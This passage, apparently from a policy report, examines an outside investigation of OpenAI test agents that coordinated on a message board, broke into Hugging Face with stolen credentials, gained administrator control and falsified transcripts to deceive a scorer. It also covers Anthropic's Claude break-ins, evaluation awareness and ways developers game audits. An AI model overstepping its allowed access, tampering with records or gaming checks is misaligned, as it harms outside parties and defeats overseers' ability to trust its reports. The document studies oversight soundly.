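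Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate. Identifying who wrote six of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share between about 16% and 68%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and could trace 25% of them. Allowing for matches it had missed, it put the share of relevant activity in the transcripts at roughly 30%. A developer is not normally the right party to check its own investigators' figures, but this result is more credible because it went against OpenAI.

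OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time OpenAI used a simple selection rule that the investigators could understand and test: it included the test runs from the incident that referred to the main message board. The investigators again traced 100 random messages and concluded that the agents in the new set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing short stretches, so the team estimated that it could see a little over 90% of what had happened there.

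The new transcripts changed both the team's findings and its confidence in them. After two visits, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. With the new transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author and follow a project from one agent to the next. They learned that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that a name they had taken for a phase of a project, which kept appearing in the messages, belonged to the agent that organised much of the work.

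If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, its account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI had no obligation to supply the rest. The investigators' main leverage was that they would otherwise have published a caveat that their account was incomplete, which works only on a developer that cares how such a caveat looks.

### What the agents did and wrote

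The investigators learned the most about how the agents worked together. When the agent that had started the message board was running low on budget, it handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that originated with the newer agent.

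Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. Some of these experiments would have been useless to an agent working alone, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer. Cooperation therefore gave the agents abilities that testing one agent at a time would not reveal. Wijk and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents were looking for a general method of deceiving the scorer but never found one.

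To study motives, the investigators had an AI model label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 agents as showing interest in the scoring program, 89 as showing interest in solutions or records of other agents' runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

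OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. But according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents could already generate the answer to any task and spent nearly all their effort making the answers look legitimate. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better might stop an agent that is looking for them but would do little about one that already has them and wants to disguise where they came from.

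Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. At least one refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulating a person to gain access. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

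The team also looked for concealment. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and an earlier scan with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' goal was to deceive the scoring program. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but the scans found only rare and weak signs of intent to hide anything from people.

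The team's answer to OpenAI's own question was that the test had contributed. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for ways to cheat, and the nature of the tasks drew it towards the software service, where it could find other agents.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The agents had also tried to corrupt the transcripts, which the investigators were using as evidence. The investigators found falsified entries in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small tests that were easy to spot. A skilful falsification might go undetected, but the team thought that if agents had managed one, there would probably also be some of middling quality, and it found none. The 7% figure is probably an underestimate, because the scan missed at least one falsified transcript that the team knew of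 from other evidence.

A similar doubt applies to the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it, so they could have changed or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely because agents had little reason to do it and every attempt shown in the transcripts failed. Unlike the NTSB, which had the door plug itself in the Boeing investigation, METR and Redwood had copies of records that the agents could have altered before OpenAI copied them.

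The team had to rely on AI for most of its reading because there was so much material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Three people reading twelve hours a day for six days could read about 4.3 million tokens, which might be the length of a single transcript.

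The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search the records and write up what they found. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked a second analysis agent to review the case. It suggested that the first might have made the action sound too worrying, because other agents on the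 message board had approved it.

The team found no instance of an analysis agent lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. This doubt weakens the finding that agents hardly ever tried to deceive people much more than it weakens claims that a person can check against the records, such as a quotation or the order of two messages. The finding about deception depends on a model's report that it had searched and found little. Another team could test it by repeating the search with a model from a different developer and having people read a random sample of the passages in which neither model found deception.

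### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI's technical report covers causes in more detail, starting with flaws in the software service, one of which had already led to an incident before the attack. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service. It rebuilt the service, closed the route the agents had used, and resumed its tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. The repair had removed an immediate cause but hadn't changed the agents' reasons for looking for a way out.

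One of those reasons was the impossible tasks. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. The two factors are hard to separate, because an agent that cannot finish its task keeps running for longer and has more time to find the board. OpenAI could separate them by giving some agents impossible tasks with small budgets and others solvable tasks with large ones.

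OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It reviewed the model's earlier training and found episodes in which agents were rewarded for cheating. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original and copied it, and training reinforced this. OpenAI reports that cheating and unauthorised probing of the environment became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

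This is good evidence that training rewarded such behaviour, and it fits what the agents did in July, but it does not show how much of that behaviour came from those rewards. OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the suspect episodes. METR and Redwood could not check the explanation. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, but following this up was out of scope.

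Earlier oversights may have contributed to the training problem. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents still had an unintended message board and access to the internet. The internal team that saw agents online in late May had also seen the message board. If OpenAI had closed both then, the agents might not have practised the behaviour during the rest of the model's training.

OpenAI says it had mostly monitored agents' chain of thought during internal coding work, and much less during research tests like this one. It claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may well be true, because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence that it would detect the next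 one. An outsider could test the claim by running the monitor on these transcripts mixed with ordinary ones and counting both correct alerts and false alarms.

The responders who let the test continue on 27 June had found that its agents were using the software service as a message board. Yet when OpenAI repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI does not explain why the information had not reached them. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and its remedies include clearer rules on who must be told and who may stop a test.

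Outsiders have confirmed parts of OpenAI's account. Hugging Face's records contained some of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, which linked the two companies' investigations. According to OpenAI, JFrog, which makes the software service, helped reproduce the flaws. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but does not list which ones. METR and Redwood confirmed that agents cooperated and that impossible tasks played a part. The explanations of training, monitoring and the company's response still rest on OpenAI's word.

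OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both findings could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from those transcripts, but neither report says so. An investigator would need to know whether they do before relying on the monitors to catch a similar attack.

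Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR and Redwood report that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw. The wording could matter a good deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when run with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. Because OpenAI changed both together, the experiments do not show which made the difference, and outsiders cannot test this without the original instructions.

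### Investigating by invitation

Critics consider the team too small and the scope too narrow. The excluded periods contained serious events. On 19 July, for example, agents running on another internal model regained administrator control of the software service using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as Astra, its next major release. An inquiry covering both models might have shown whether the problem was specific to one training run.

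Others object to calling the inquiry independent. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and computing power, and could remove non-public information from the report. It could also decline to invite METR or Redwood next time. This gives the investigators a reason to avoid offending OpenAI, even if nobody asks for a favourable finding.

Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. They think it is very valuable for independent researchers to start early, and that developers should not come to regret sharing information about such incidents. They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent.

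There were strong reasons to start early. OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation, so the outside investigators could influence which records it collected. OpenAI's researchers could also explain data they had just assembled. A body with legal powers might have obtained more, but none was available in July, and after a few months' delay, records could have been lost and memories could have faded.

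Voluntary access is a weaker explanation for the investigation's narrow scope. OpenAI had good reason to limit the use of a dangerous model and to protect details of its training. But it could have let the investigators read the 27 June alerts and interview the people who handled them without letting them use the model or revealing those details. The report is best read as a reliable account of most of the agents' activity over one week, with clear statements of what the investigators could not check. It does not independently establish whether OpenAI ran its tests responsibly.

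### Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents

Anthropic's four break-ins were simpler. A misconfigured internet connection made them possible. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler identifies the outside partner in the first three incidents as Irregular and says Irregular was conducting a parallel investigation. Anthropic attributes all four incidents to the same partner.

The instructions may have made matters worse. They wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access and, according to Anthropic, set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Claude's conduct is therefore harder to interpret than that of OpenAI's agents, which knowingly went past a limit set in ExploitGym's instructions. An investigator could rerun the tests with an explicit limit to see whether Claude still attacks systems outside it.

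Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September. In July it relied on Claude's chain of thought as evidence of what the model believed at the time. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", as quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. For the new assessment, Anthropic regenerated parts of the transcripts to see what else the model might have done, ran further probes outside the original context, and analysed the model's activations.

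These methods led Anthropic to attribute the incidents to misread evidence and harmful persistence. It calls the persistence recklessness and was most concerned about it in Claude Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Neither fault was new. noze notes that Anthropic had already documented one Claude model rationalising price-fixing and another searching for users' credentials, though with less severe results.

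In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood's account of why the agents attacked rests mostly on what the agents wrote, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. METR and Redwood had far more of this evidence, from hundreds of agents, and the agents often acted as their written reasoning would predict, so the account is probably sounder than Anthropic's first one. But without access to the research model, METR and Redwood could not run the kind of experiments that led Anthropic to change its mind.

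Anthropic's methods were stronger on this point, but it applied them to its own models. Anthropic says its agreement with METR, announced in September, gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period. METR could therefore look for a broader pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI.

### How far each inquiry got

The table compares the three published accounts by the level of cause they address. A dash marks a point not established here.

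| Level of cause | METR and Redwood on OpenAI | OpenAI on itself | Anthropic on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's configuration | Partly: confirmed the role of impossible tasks and the shared service; did not assess security | Strong: identified the flaws, and the software's maker helped to reproduce them | Strong on the immediate cause, an internet connection left open by mistake |
| Model's reasoning | Detailed, but based on what agents wrote, with no experiments on the main model | Partly: preliminary experiments with different instructions and software | Stronger: tested by regenerating transcripts and examining activations |
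| What training rewarded | Out of scope | Plausible: found rewarded cheating that increased during training, but reports no retraining experiment | – |
| Management decisions | Out of scope | Partly: gives dates and missed signals, but not why the warnings failed to reach leaders | – |

The outside investigators did their best work on the agents' reasoning, but they did not have access to the research model that powered 95% of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the other 5%, is still available, so outsiders could run it again in a sealed copy of the July test and change one condition at a time. They could do the same with the research model only if OpenAI brought it out of storage.

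## How advance notice lets a developer prepare

The attack on Hugging Face was over before METR and Redwood Research began work at OpenAI. OpenAI could choose which records to hand over, but it could no longer change what its agents had done. Auditing a developer's current practices is harder, because the developer may change them before the auditor arrives.

Advance notice is how long before an examination starts the developer learns that it will happen and what it will cover. A developer that knows the subject as well as the date can put all its effort into that subject instead of having to prepare everything.

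### Four effects of notice

A developer may use advance notice to fix a problem permanently. Suppose it learns in March that an auditor will examine its monitoring of AI agents in May. It discovers that the monitors miss a new coding tool and closes the gap. The audit has improved safety before it starts, but the auditor finds a working system and may never learn that the gap existed. Anthropic's fourth break-in was discovered in a similar way, while staff were collecting transcripts for METR.

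On the day of the visit, temporary compliance looks the same as lasting compliance. A developer might extend its monitors to a coding tool in May and withdraw them in June, after the visit, perhaps because they use a lot of computing power or slow researchers down.

A developer can select the evidence an auditor sees without changing the practice being audited. It might supply its best-documented project or put forward employees who know the safety policies well. Mother Jones reports that, under agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026, OpenAI selects the staff Apollo Research may speak to, and Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. A developer can select evidence without notice, but having weeks to compare the options helps it choose more favorable evidence.

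Coaching affects what employees say. American hospitals now often train staff in "survey readiness" for accreditation inspections, according to AcademyHealth, a health research organisation. Some coaching is legitimate, such as reminding staff which facts are confidential. Employees can also become cautious without being coached. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

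An auditor can tell a lasting repair from temporary compliance only by measuring repeatedly. A rise in monitoring coverage before the visit was temporary compliance if coverage falls back in the following month, and a repair if it stays up. To check for favorable selection, the auditor can compare the transcripts the developer supplied with a random sample from the same weeks. Interview answers that agree with each other but not with the dated records suggest that the developer coached its staff.

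### What compliance costs with and without notice

Advance notice could let a developer save money by complying only around an audit. Suppose, using invented figures, that full monitoring of a company's AI agents costs $10 million a year, and that an auditor announces a one-month visit two months ahead. The developer could run the monitoring for only those three months, at a cost of $2.5 million, plus $0.5 million to set it up and take it down. Complying around the visit would then cost $3 million, which is $7 million less than complying all year.

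The developer could also ignore the requirement and risk a penalty, meaning everything it would lose if an auditor reported the lapse, including customers, investors and any fine. If the penalty is $30 million and the auditor has a 50% chance of catching the lapse, ignoring the requirement costs $15 million on average, and temporary compliance is by far the cheapest choice.

Raising the penalty would not persuade the developer to keep the monitoring on for the rest of the year, because a developer that complies during the visit never pays it. A penalty above $6 million ($3 million ÷ 0.5) only makes temporary compliance cheaper than not complying at all.

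If the auditor arrives unannounced, the developer can no longer wait for a date. Let *C* be the yearly cost of complying, *P* the penalty, *q* the chance of a visit in a given year, and *d* the chance that the auditor catches a lapse that is there to be found. Complying all year is cheaper than not complying when:

*q* × *d* × *P* > *C*

The penalty must therefore exceed *C* ÷ (*q* × *d*). With *C* at $10 million, the smallest sufficient penalties are:

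| Chance of a visit in the year | Auditor catches 90% of lapses | Auditor catches 50% | Auditor catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $11 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $22 million | $40 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $111 million | $200 million | $1 billion |

Making visits unannounced does little to improve compliance if visits are rare or auditors miss most lapses. A developer facing a $30 million penalty would comply all year if an unannounced visit were certain and the auditor caught half of all lapses, but not if the chance of a visit were 50%.

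The developer might also comply for part of the year and hope that the visit falls in that part. If it complies for a share *s* of the year, its expected cost in this model is *s* × *C* + (1 − *s*) × *q* × *d* × *P*. This is linear in *s*, so partial compliance never costs less than both full compliance and none.

An audit with short notice works as well as one with no notice if the developer needs longer than the notice period to correct the lapse. If monitoring takes two months to set up, a week's warning is of little use to a developer that has no monitoring.

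The model so far includes only the cost of monitoring, but monitoring also prevents incidents that would cost the developer money. If these savings come to $6 million a year, and an unannounced visit is certain to happen and has a 50% detection rate, the penalty needed falls from $20 million to $8 million (($10 million − $6 million) ÷ 0.5). With an announced visit, three months of monitoring would bring a quarter of the savings, so the developer would choose to monitor all year only if the yearly savings exceeded about $9.3 million ($7 million ÷ 0.75). Advance notice therefore does the least harm when a developer already has its own reasons to want the safeguard.

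In the model, a developer knows about its lapse and decides whether to correct it. Most of the failures that became public in 2026 look more like oversights. No penalty could have made Anthropic close an internet connection that it believed was already closed. Notice may help in such cases by giving staff a reason to look. In Olken's experiment with Indonesian roads, officials told villages about the audits in advance, and less money went missing. But the villages were told before they spent the money, and the finished road remained as evidence. A developer that knows in January that an auditor will later examine the whole year's logs is in a similar position.

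### What a developer can arrange

A developer can change some kinds of evidence in minutes but can barely change others once they exist. The table covers the kinds that a developer could most easily prepare before an auditor's visit.

| Evidence | What could change before a visit | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer supplies a different version from the one in use | A comparison with the files on the servers that handle real requests |
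| Monitoring coverage | The developer monitors more agents, or has more staff reading alerts | Daily counts of monitored runs and alerts for the months before and after |
| Documents | Staff write or tidy up a policy that the company had not followed | The document's version history, and decisions made before its latest edit |
| Interviewees | Managers put forward well-informed or loyal employees | A random draw by the auditor from a full staff list, including people who have left |

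Model versions usually differ for innocent reasons, since developers keep changing a model until release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. Testing both lets an assessor check whether a result from an early version still holds, but it does not cover changes made after release.

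From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI was expanding the system at the time, so the two organisations judged it as it had existed on and before 21 July, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That cut-off excluded improvements made during the review, but not any that OpenAI had made between agreeing to the review and 21 July. A cut-off before the first conversation about a review would have excluded those too.

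Time-stamped logs, past transcripts and the history of a company's code are harder to alter before an audit because one action leaves traces in several places. If a developer switched on a monitor last week, the change appears in the settings history, the bill for computing power and the number of alerts. To make the monitor look a year old, someone would have to alter all of these consistently, and colleagues might notice. Code history is also stored in several places, since employees often have copies on their own machines.

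An administrator can edit such records, and a retention rule can delete them before an auditor asks for them. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. A developer could guard against later changes by sending an outsider a daily hash of its logs, which is a short code computed from their contents. If anyone altered a log afterwards, an auditor who recomputed the hash would get a different code. A matching code can prove that the log has not changed since that day, but not that it was complete or accurate when the developer stored it.

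### How much notice AI developers have had

Every audit of non-public information described so far needed the developer's consent, so none was unannounced. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of such work. It is harder to establish exactly how much notice developers had, because the published accounts mostly give the dates of the work, not when the developer first learned what the auditors would examine.

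Anthropic probably had long notice of METR's study of how much AI was speeding up its research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that the company had started the process "earlier in the year". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR used staff interviews and data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

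The Hugging Face investigation moved much faster. METR and Redwood submitted a draft three days after reaching their agreement with OpenAI, which left the company little time to prepare in between. But OpenAI had already been investigating the attack.

A developer knows in advance about outside tests done before a model's release, because it sets the release date and supplies the model. OpenAI says it coordinated the outside assessments of GPT-5 itself, which covered topics including deception and offensive cybersecurity.

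The test closest to an unannounced one was METR's evaluation of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists both as having had "no company involvement", and its other tests of that period as partnerships. DeepSeek could not prepare a special version for METR, because METR tested models that were already public. But METR could examine only the models, not DeepSeek's internal practices.

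| Examination | When | What the developer knew or arranged |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Published February and March 2025 | No company involvement |
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | August to October 2025 | Anthropic agreed the scope and wrote the report under review |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Four companies agreed to take part and supplied models and information |
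| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | OpenAI hosted the reviewers, who judged the system as of 21 July or earlier |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | 29 July to 26 August 2026 | OpenAI agreed the questions and chose the period, but the events were over |
| METR's study of research at Anthropic | Data from mid-August to late October 2026 | Anthropic invited METR "earlier in the year" |

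Several of these examinations looked at a past situation, which makes preparation less useful. Alongside its study of research at Anthropic, METR reviewed part of the company's August risk report and judged the models that existed on 15 July. By November, Anthropic could not change what those models had been able to do in July, but it could still influence which records METR saw.

Regular audits may give developers more notice in future. METR planned to repeat its Frontier Risk Report exercise periodically, and a company that has taken part once knows roughly when the next round will come and what METR will ask.

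### Evidence from hospitals and workplaces

No experiment has compared announced and unannounced audits of AI developers. Other fields have relevant measurements, but these come from inspections of hospital wards and factories.

American hospitals receive unannounced accreditation inspections that each last about a week. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller describes how Harvard researchers used these weeks to test whether being watched changes the results of medical care. They studied patients in the public Medicare programme at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, comparing 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after.

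Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one death fewer per 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. Infections and the other safety measures inspectors focus on did not change significantly, so the researchers suggest that staff were generally more vigilant.

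The improvement disappeared after the inspectors left, so it was clearly temporary compliance, or at least temporary care. It occurred even though the inspectors gave no advance notice. An unannounced visit stops people from preparing, but they still behave differently while the inspectors are there. Engineers at an AI developer might likewise answer alerts faster during an auditor's visit. To find out how they normally respond, the auditor would need logs from weeks when no outsider was there.

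A Danish experiment is the best evidence against the idea that notice matters. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, invited all 30 of Denmark's public hospitals, and 23 took part. The researchers gave each a date for a management meeting and let it believe that inspectors would come two days before. Inspectors came when expected at 11 randomly chosen hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. In both groups, teams of one doctor and one nurse used the same 113 indicators, which produced 16,202 usable ratings.

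Hospitals inspected by surprise complied fully on 96.0% of ratings, and those given notice on 96.5%. After adjustment, the surprise group was 0.6 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval, 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher). Ehlers and colleagues had expected surprise to double the share of ratings that fell short, from 5% to 10%. Ratings from the same hospital resembled each other much more than the researchers had assumed, which made the trial less sensitive, but the confidence interval still excludes a gap of 5 points.

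The cost model predicts the same result, because the Danish hospitals had almost nothing to lose. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the ratings would stay private and would not affect accreditation, so notice gave hospitals no added reason to prepare. American hospitals can lose their accreditation, which AcademyHealth notes can damage their reputation or even close them. The trial is good evidence that surprise reveals little when stakes are low and compliance is already high, but weak evidence about a developer that is preparing to sell shares or defend a safety claim.

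Ehlers and colleagues also mention an Australian pilot study of short-notice inspections, which indicated that more organisations would fall below the accreditation threshold than in their previous inspections.

Whether inspections lead to lasting repair is a separate question from whether they are announced in advance. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it had not inspected. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no detectable harm to sales or employment.

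The regulator chose the workplaces at random, but Levine and colleagues had to build the comparison group themselves because they could not tell which other firms had been in the draw. The Department of Labor, in its review of the paper, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The finding that inspections reduced injuries supports choosing at random whom to inspect, but the researchers did not test whether a warning would have weakened the effect. Injuries at work are also much easier to count than weaknesses in an AI developer's safeguards.

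### A certificate weeks before a fire

In 2012, two inspectors visited Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, and certified it under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that a fire later trapped hundreds of workers in the building. The fire killed up to 260 people on 11 September, three weeks after the certification, according to The News International.

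The facts of the case are disputed, though it is often cited as proof that factories stage compliance for inspectors. RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate, says the factory met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that pictures taken afterwards showed substantially different conditions. That would fit temporary compliance. According to The Express Tribune, Karamat Ali, who directed a Pakistani labour research institute, maintains that RINA certified the factory without any inspection. RINA says subcontractors visited. Neither account establishes whether the factory knew the audit date beforehand, so the case cannot be used to measure the effect of notice.

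Some conditions can change quickly. Even during a surprise inspection, a manager can unlock an exit while the inspector is still at reception, and lock it again that evening. Many settings at an AI developer are just as easy to reverse, including which agents a monitor covers and which websites a test environment can reach. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes at an AI company can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when a key assumption no longer holds.

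### When the system recognises the test

Even if the company gets no notice of an audit, the system under test can detect the test and behave differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected tests using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure, according to the agency's list, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

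Volkswagen's software could detect an emissions test without advance notice of the date because the EPA followed the same standard procedure every time. A surprise test using that procedure would have produced the same clean result. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that in September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers it would add tests to look for defeat devices and would no longer rely on laboratory testing alone.

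Evaluation awareness in AI models raises the same problem. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions clues such as inconsistent answers from software tools, artificial data, and obstacles that look designed to test one particular behaviour. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Published descriptions of a test can also give a model clues. The ExploitGym paper led OpenAI's agents to believe that a scorer read their transcripts.

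Volkswagen's cars always did better in the test than on the road, but a model may behave better or worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being tested, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected the opposite, and suggests that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks a test is measuring. A model that takes a warning for part of a puzzle may try to get around it. Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's break-ins, where Claude tended to disregard signs that it was on the real internet. Models that did better in OpenAI's tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

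To correct a test result, an auditor would need to know how often the model recognised the test and how much this changed its behaviour. METR recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness in its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, but the review's summary gives no rate. OpenAI reports the direction of the difference it found but not its size. Any count based on what models write is likely to be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

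The rule of three shows how much could depend on the missing figure. Ordinarily, 3,000 clean tests put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. But if the model recognised 80% of the tests and always behaved well when it did, only the other 600 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to about 1 in 200. If the model recognised every test, the 3,000 clean results would provide no evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

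A finding of misbehaviour is stronger evidence than a clean result, because it at least shows that the model is capable of the act. An auditor still has to ask whether the model would do the same outside a test. The auditor can check this by measuring the same behaviour in a random sample of transcripts from ordinary use, much as the environmental agency tested cars on the road. OpenAI observes its models in real use alongside its fixed tests. To do this independently, an outsider would need access to customers' conversations or the company's internal work, with strict protection for both.

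### Designs that reduce the value of preparation

Sampling past records is the most promising remedy, because it makes the date of the visit matter much less. Suppose a developer's monitoring fails for two weeks in a year. An auditor who inspects it on one random day has a 3.8% chance of seeing the failure (14 ÷ 365). If the visit is announced, the developer could make sure that monitoring works that day, which would reduce the chance to zero. An auditor who instead checks the logs for 50 random days from the past year has about an 86% chance of including at least one day of the failure (1 − (1 − 14/365)^50).

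This calculation assumes that the logs are complete and would show the gap. Keeping them takes storage and creates a second copy of sensitive material that someone might steal. It also conflicts with agreements under which a developer deletes customers' data after 30 days or stores none at all. A developer could keep daily counts of monitored runs after deleting the transcripts, which would preserve evidence about coverage.

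Random timing is cheaper, but some schedules still let a developer predict the visit. American hospitals can expect an inspection every 18 to 36 months, so one that has waited 35 months knows that the inspectors are about to arrive. If auditors promise exactly one surprise visit a year, a developer can relax after it, and a developer that has had none by December knows that one is coming that month. The auditor could instead draw lots each month, with a one-in-twelve chance of a visit, so that past visits would not help a developer predict the next one. However, about 35% of years would then pass without a visit ((11/12)^12), and some others would have two or more. Auditors would also have to keep people free for visits that might not happen, which is difficult when the field has so few of them.

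Short-notice access requires the developer to admit an auditor within, say, two days of a request. It works for evidence that takes weeks to arrange, such as a working monitoring system, but does little for a setting that someone can change in an hour. Standing access to logs works better for those settings. The auditor, or an embedded evaluator, could query a read-only copy at any time without telling the developer which dates or systems they were checking. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration, and periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance. Standing access is expensive to build securely, and the developer would have to keep records of the auditor's queries away from the teams being audited.

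Developers have good reasons to want notice. An outsider with access to unreleased models and security weaknesses is a risk, and AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. CNA reports that in the review of OpenAI's monitoring, the company escorted both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. These precautions had to be arranged beforehand. Auditors need time as well. In the Hugging Face investigation, the first set of transcripts was incomplete. If an auditor arrives without warning, the only engineer who understands the data may be unavailable.

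However, advance notice also has drawbacks. Hospitals usually learn the date of an inspection 6 to 12 months ahead, and Danish doctors complained that preparing for it took time away from patients. In the Danish trial, surprise inspections caused no more inconvenience than announced ones, and inspectors reported positive reactions from managers and staff.

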